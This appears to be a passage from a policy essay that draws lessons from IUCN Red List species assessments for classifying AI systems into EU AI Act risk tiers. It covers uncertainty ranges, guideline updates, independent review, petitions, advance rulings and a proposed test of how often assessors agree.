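The midpoints of the totals are 29,000 and 16,000, so the best estimate is a decline of 45%. The smallest plausible decline is 26% (from 25,000 to 18,500) and the largest is 59% (from 33,000 to 13,500). Under criterion A, a 45% decline makes the species Vulnerable and a 59% decline makes it Endangered. A 26% decline falls just short of Vulnerable and would probably make it Near Threatened. The plausible categories therefore range from Near Threatened to Endangered.

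The assessors must still list one category, and a cautious assessor will choose a higher one than an assessor who wants strong evidence first. IUCN tries to remove this difference by asking all assessors to be "precautionary but realistic," regardless of a species' economic or ecological importance. On a scale where lower numbers are more cautious, it suggests a setting of perhaps 0.40 to 0.49, just below the middle.

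The example's category is still not quite settled. A setting just below the middle should move the estimate only a little above 45%, which points to Vulnerable. But under the same guidelines, a precautionary assessor would choose the higher category when the plausible values span two threatened categories, which points to Endangered.

The span also depends on how assessors combine the ranges. Adding up all the extremes assumes that every estimate is as wrong as it can be and that all the errors push the result the same way. IUCN also allows assessors to draw values at random from each range and repeat the calculation thousands of times. If the errors are independent and all values within a range are equally likely, about 90% of the results will lie between 37% and 51%. The span then no longer includes Near Threatened, and the chance that the species is Endangered is about one in ten.

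Reporting a span of plausible categories helps most when assessors disagree because facts are missing or a case is close to a cut-off. In the experiment with extinct and surviving relatives, allowing for uncertainty and combining assessors' judgements improved the results. Software such as RAMAS accepts ranges and calculates a category with its plausible alternatives, so most of the extra work is in justifying each range. Readers can miss the span because the Red List displays one category and leaves the span in the supporting documents.

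### An AI system without a settled use

Suppose a company has built software that ranks incoming messages by urgency but hasn't decided who its customers will be.

| Possible use | Tier under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Sorts an online shop's emails for its staff | minimal risk |
| Also replies to the shop's customers | limited risk |
| Ranks emergency patients for a hospital | high-risk |

The company could report its tier like this: "Our system's tier could range from minimal to high-risk. Our best estimate is minimal, because our only signed customer is a shop whose staff write the replies. The tier will change if we add automatic replies or accept a hospital's offer, and we will reassess before doing either." An official who read only "minimal risk" wouldn't know that a single contract could subject the company to most of the Act's duties.

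However, the fish population declined by a definite amount, even if nobody knows what it was, whereas the company can decide what uses to sell its software for. Automatically choosing the highest plausible tier would put almost any flexible software in the high-risk tier. It makes more sense to base the tier on the uses the company offers, and to use the range of plausible tiers to list the changes that would require a new assessment. The company could shorten that list by excluding hospital use, provided its advertisements didn't contradict the exclusion.

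A span of plausible tiers can also skip one in the middle. If a species has a small range but assessors can't tell whether it meets a second condition, it may be either Endangered or Near Threatened. IUCN lets them choose Vulnerable, the category in between, as the most plausible. The scheduler with "learned availability" is likewise either high-risk or almost free of duties. But calling it "limited risk" would be useless, because that tier's duty to tell workers they are dealing with a machine is unrelated to whether the scheduler scores their behaviour.

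Ranges can't resolve disputes about what a rule means. *The treatment of uncertainty and the structure of the IUCN threatened species* points out that these methods need criteria with a clear logical structure. Lawyers still disagree about whether the four conditions in Article 6(3) are the only grounds for exemption, so two companies could apply different rules to the same facts and report different ranges.

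### Stable criteria and changing guidelines

IUCN has not changed the Red List's criteria since 2001. Instead, it clarifies unclear terms through its guidelines, which it has updated 16 times. One update specified how to measure the area a species occupies, which assessors do by counting occupied squares on a grid. If a plant grows at nine small sites that are far apart, squares one kilometre wide give an area of 9 km², which is under the 10 km² limit for Critically Endangered. Squares two kilometres wide give 36 km². If the plant met the other conditions, its category could therefore depend on the size of the squares. The guidelines now require two-kilometre squares.

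The guidelines also cover gaps in the data. In another of IUCN's examples, a species numbered 20,000 in 1961 and 14,000 in 1981, but assessors need its decline from 1941 to 2001. The decline is 30% if it happened only between the two counts, 66% if the species lost the same percentage each year, 69% if it lost the same number each year, and 76% if the decline accelerated. The species is Vulnerable if the decline is 30% and Endangered in the other three cases. IUCN tells assessors to choose the pattern that fits the threat. For example, hunters who kill the same share of a population each year cause a steady percentage decline. If nothing favours one pattern over another, assessors should report the whole range of estimates.

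Changing the criteria is much harder. In their 2026 review, Akçakaya and colleagues say that anyone who proposes a major change should show that the revised criteria predict extinction, using evidence independent of the existing categories. The proposer should also consider both false alarms and missed species, and keep the overall level of risk in each category roughly constant. Akçakaya and colleagues know of no published proposal that meets all these conditions.

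This arrangement has reduced some disagreements, but *Bridging the research-implementation gap in IUCN Red List assessments* (Cazalis, Di Marco and colleagues) still reports "substantial discrepancies" among regions and groups of species. It reports that 18% of assessments were out of date, so the list mixes categories assigned under different versions of the guidelines. Assessors must also learn guidelines that have grown to more than 100 pages.

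Lawmakers have already rewritten the AI Act's definition of "safety component" before most of its high-risk duties have started, and the Commission is still finishing its guidelines. If the Commission numbered each version of the guidelines and listed the changes, providers would at least know which old assessments they need to revisit.

### Training and independent review

According to IUCN, most mistakes with the Red List's measurements come from applying its definitions incorrectly. Training is meant to prevent these mistakes. New assessors take an online course, and National Red List describes workshops, usually four days long, where IUCN trainers teach national assessors.

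Training assessors seems sensible, but the species experiments described earlier didn't compare trained assessors with untrained ones. Simpler aids have had mixed results. A short rubric helped people classify AI systems, but a decision tree seemed to help only with obvious cases. Instructors could test a course's effect by giving students ten cases at the start and ten similar ones at the end. Half the students should get the sets in the opposite order, in case one set is easier.

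Independent review can catch mistakes that training doesn't prevent. The 2017–2020 rules from IUCN (2016) required at least one named reviewer, who had taken no part in the assessment, to agree with the category based on the documents. Assessors and reviewers had to declare conflicts of interest. Reviewers normally had three months, and IUCN staff made the final checks. For birds, BirdLife International's *Red List changes forum* also publishes proposed changes so anyone can comment before a decision.

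Reviewers who see the proposed answer may just accept it, as in the survey of German AI startups. Having reviewers choose a tier before they see the first answer would be a better check, but it takes more time. A regulator could do this for a random sample of cases and for any case whose span crosses an important boundary.

### Petitions

People who disagree with a published category can petition IUCN's Standards and Petitions Committee, whose rulings are binding. The committee ignores economic arguments. It also writes the guidelines, so it can clarify a rule for everyone after a dispute reveals a problem.

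Petitions are too rare to check many listings. IUCN (2024) reports that the committee ruled on one petition in 2023, when the Red List covered more than 150,000 species. Petitions can also be slow. For the long-tailed macaque, more than two years passed between the first petition, which NABR (2024) dates to 11 September 2023, and the new assessment.

Meanwhile, the list flagged the macaque as "under petition", according to IUCN's *What's New* page. An AI register could easily use a similar flag. A company checking how a regulator had classified a similar product would then know that the product's tier was in dispute and might not be a reliable precedent.

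### Software for the calculations

Red List assessors have often drawn range maps by hand and searched many sources for population data. In *Accelerating and standardising IUCN Red List assessments with sRedList*, Cazalis, Di Marco and colleagues describe a free online platform that does much of this work. It collects records of where people have found a species, removes doubtful ones, draws a map, and estimates range size and habitat loss. The main steps take 5 to 15 minutes on average.

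The platform, sRedList, doesn't assign the category. Assessors can correct its results and choose settings that affect them, such as how old a record can be and how to draw the edge of the range. Two assessors could therefore still produce different maps, but a reviewer who had their settings could find out why. The platform can't estimate declines from causes other than habitat loss, such as hunting or disease.

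Canada's questionnaire for government AI systems also calculates the score for the assessor. Software could help with AI Act assessments by checking that a provider has answered every question and by comparing the provider's manual with its advertisements, but it couldn't determine whether a review by an official is "meaningful". Using the same software also leads assessors to make the same mistakes. For example, if a satellite map labels palm plantations as forest, everyone who relies on it will underestimate how much habitat forest animals have lost, and their agreement will be misleading.

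### Asking the regulator first

A company can avoid some disputes by asking the regulator which tier a product belongs in before building or selling it. Section 513(g) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets anyone describe a medical device and its intended use to the FDA and ask which class and requirements apply. The agency has 60 days to reply and charges a fee of several thousand dollars, with a discount for small businesses. The reply is an opinion based on the facts in the request, not permission to sell the device or a formal classification decision.

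This procedure helps most when a company has the facts but can't tell how the regulator will read a rule. It does less for consistency across companies, because the FDA doesn't routinely publish its replies. Two companies with similar devices could get different answers without knowing it. The agency does publish its De Novo decisions, so later companies can rely on them.

Developers of AI medical devices can already use section 513(g). For other kinds of AI, no regulator appears to offer a formal ruling on a product's tier on request, as of early December 2026. The EU has partial equivalents. The Commission runs a help desk for questions about the AI Act, but its answers aren't binding. The Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise and advise companies that are developing or testing AI systems. A company that follows this advice in good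 faith is protected from fines under the Act, but joining a sandbox is a lot of work for a company that only wants to know its product's tier.

In its 2023 negotiating position, the European Parliament proposed something closer to an advance ruling. Providers that considered a listed system not to be high-risk would have had to notify an authority, which would have had three months to object. The final Act instead lets providers decide for themselves, subject to later checks. Parliament's version would have caught some mistakes before sale, but authorities would have needed enough staff to read every notification, and a missed deadline could have looked like approval.

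A voluntary procedure would be cheaper. The authority could publish each answer without the company's name, along with the facts that decided it and any facts that would have changed it. The European manual on borderline medical devices publishes agreements between authorities in a similar way. A published answer on "learned availability" would be useful to every company that makes schedulers, even if it wasn't the answer the company that asked had wanted.

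Companies asking an authority about a product's tier might describe the product selectively, or submit several versions of the description to find wording that earns a lower tier. The authority's answer should therefore apply only if the description is accurate and complete. The authority should also link repeated requests about the same product, because repeated changes to one sentence may reveal which fact the company hopes to avoid stating.

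### Can more consistency make a scheme worse?

With a precise rule, companies know exactly what they have to avoid. A developer that wants to stay out of the AI Act's systemic-risk tier can plan a training run that uses slightly less than 10^25 operations. A vague rule, such as one about "significant" risk, leaves the developer less certain and the regulator with more room to respond to an unexpected product.

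But companies can game vague rules too, by choosing the reading that suits them. Gaming a precise rule is sometimes easier to detect. Suppose Canadian departments published 30 scores just below the cut-off for level III and only three just above it. Auditors would know to check the answers behind those 30 scores first, although the pattern wouldn't prove cheating, since a department might have improved a system to reach the lower level.

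Discussion between assessors can't correct a mistake they all share, and their agreement may make the wrong answer look more certain. A confident colleague can also persuade the others to drop a correct objection. Assessors should therefore record their own answers before they talk, and the regulator should keep any dissenting answers. Inspecting the software in a few cases would show whether the documents had misled everyone.

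Review also takes time. If a provider updates its shift planner every month and review takes three months, the authority will approve a version that is already three updates old. Reviewing only updates that change the system's purpose, data or influence on decisions would reduce the delay. The provider would then have to judge which updates qualify, so the authority would need to check some of the updates the provider left out.

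Removing a tier also reduces disagreement. In the earlier model, assessors' errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. If systems' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, two assessors will disagree on about 11% of systems when there are two tiers with a cut-off at 50, and on about 23% when there are three tiers with cut-offs at 33 and 67.

However, each of those disagreements matters less. If the duties cost €0 in the bottom tier, €50,000 in the middle and €100,000 at the top, the middle tier doubles the number of disagreements but halves the amount at stake in each, so the average difference between two assessors' answers is about €11,000 per system with or without it. The middle tier also matches the duties to the risk more closely, so it is probably worth keeping if its duties really are intermediate and disputes about it cost little.

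The duties in the AI Act's "limited risk" tier can also apply to high-risk systems, so the tier isn't intermediate in this way. Regulators could drop the label and ask separately whether a system is high-risk and whether it has a feature that requires a notice.

### A test an AI regulator could run

There is no strong evidence that any of these procedures works for AI, but a regulator could gather some fairly cheaply. It could start with 120 real systems, half chosen at random from the market and half from cases that two experienced assessors had found difficult in a quick screening. The screening should begin with a random sample, so that the regulator can also estimate how common difficult cases are.

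Each assessor would get an identical file for a system, with its manual, advertisements, technical documentation and a list of the data it uses. The file wouldn't include the provider's own tier. Six people would assess each system without consulting each other, including officials from different countries, company compliance staff and independent lawyers. For every system, they would record:

- the tier they would assign and any others they consider plausible
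- the provision that decided it
- any missing fact that could change their answer

These reasons would show whether the regulator needs to require better documentation, add an example to the guidelines or issue a ruling.

The test could also measure how pressure affects the tiers assessors choose. The regulator could randomly tell half the assessors of each system that they were advising a provider that hoped to avoid the high-risk tier, and tell the others that they were working for the authority. Both groups would assess the same files, so the files could not explain why the first group chose lower tiers, if it did. Assessors could also reassess ten systems six months later, mixed with new ones, to show how consistent each assessor is over time.

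The regulator should publish the results for difficult and randomly chosen systems separately. Suppose pairs of assessors agree on 60% of difficult systems and 96% of ordinary ones. If the test uses equal numbers of each, overall agreement is 78%. If only a tenth of systems on the market are difficult, agreement across the market is about 92% (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 96%). Both results are useful, but a company with a difficult product needs the 60% figure.

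It should also publish agreement for each tier. The sample is large enough to reveal serious problems but not small improvements. With one pair of assessors for each of 60 difficult systems, 60% agreement would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Six assessors per system would reduce this somewhat.

At two hours per assessment, the main test would take 1,440 hours, or less than one person's working year. The regulator could then revise its guidelines and repeat the test with new systems and new assessors, because a test that reused the old files would partly measure how well people remembered the answers.
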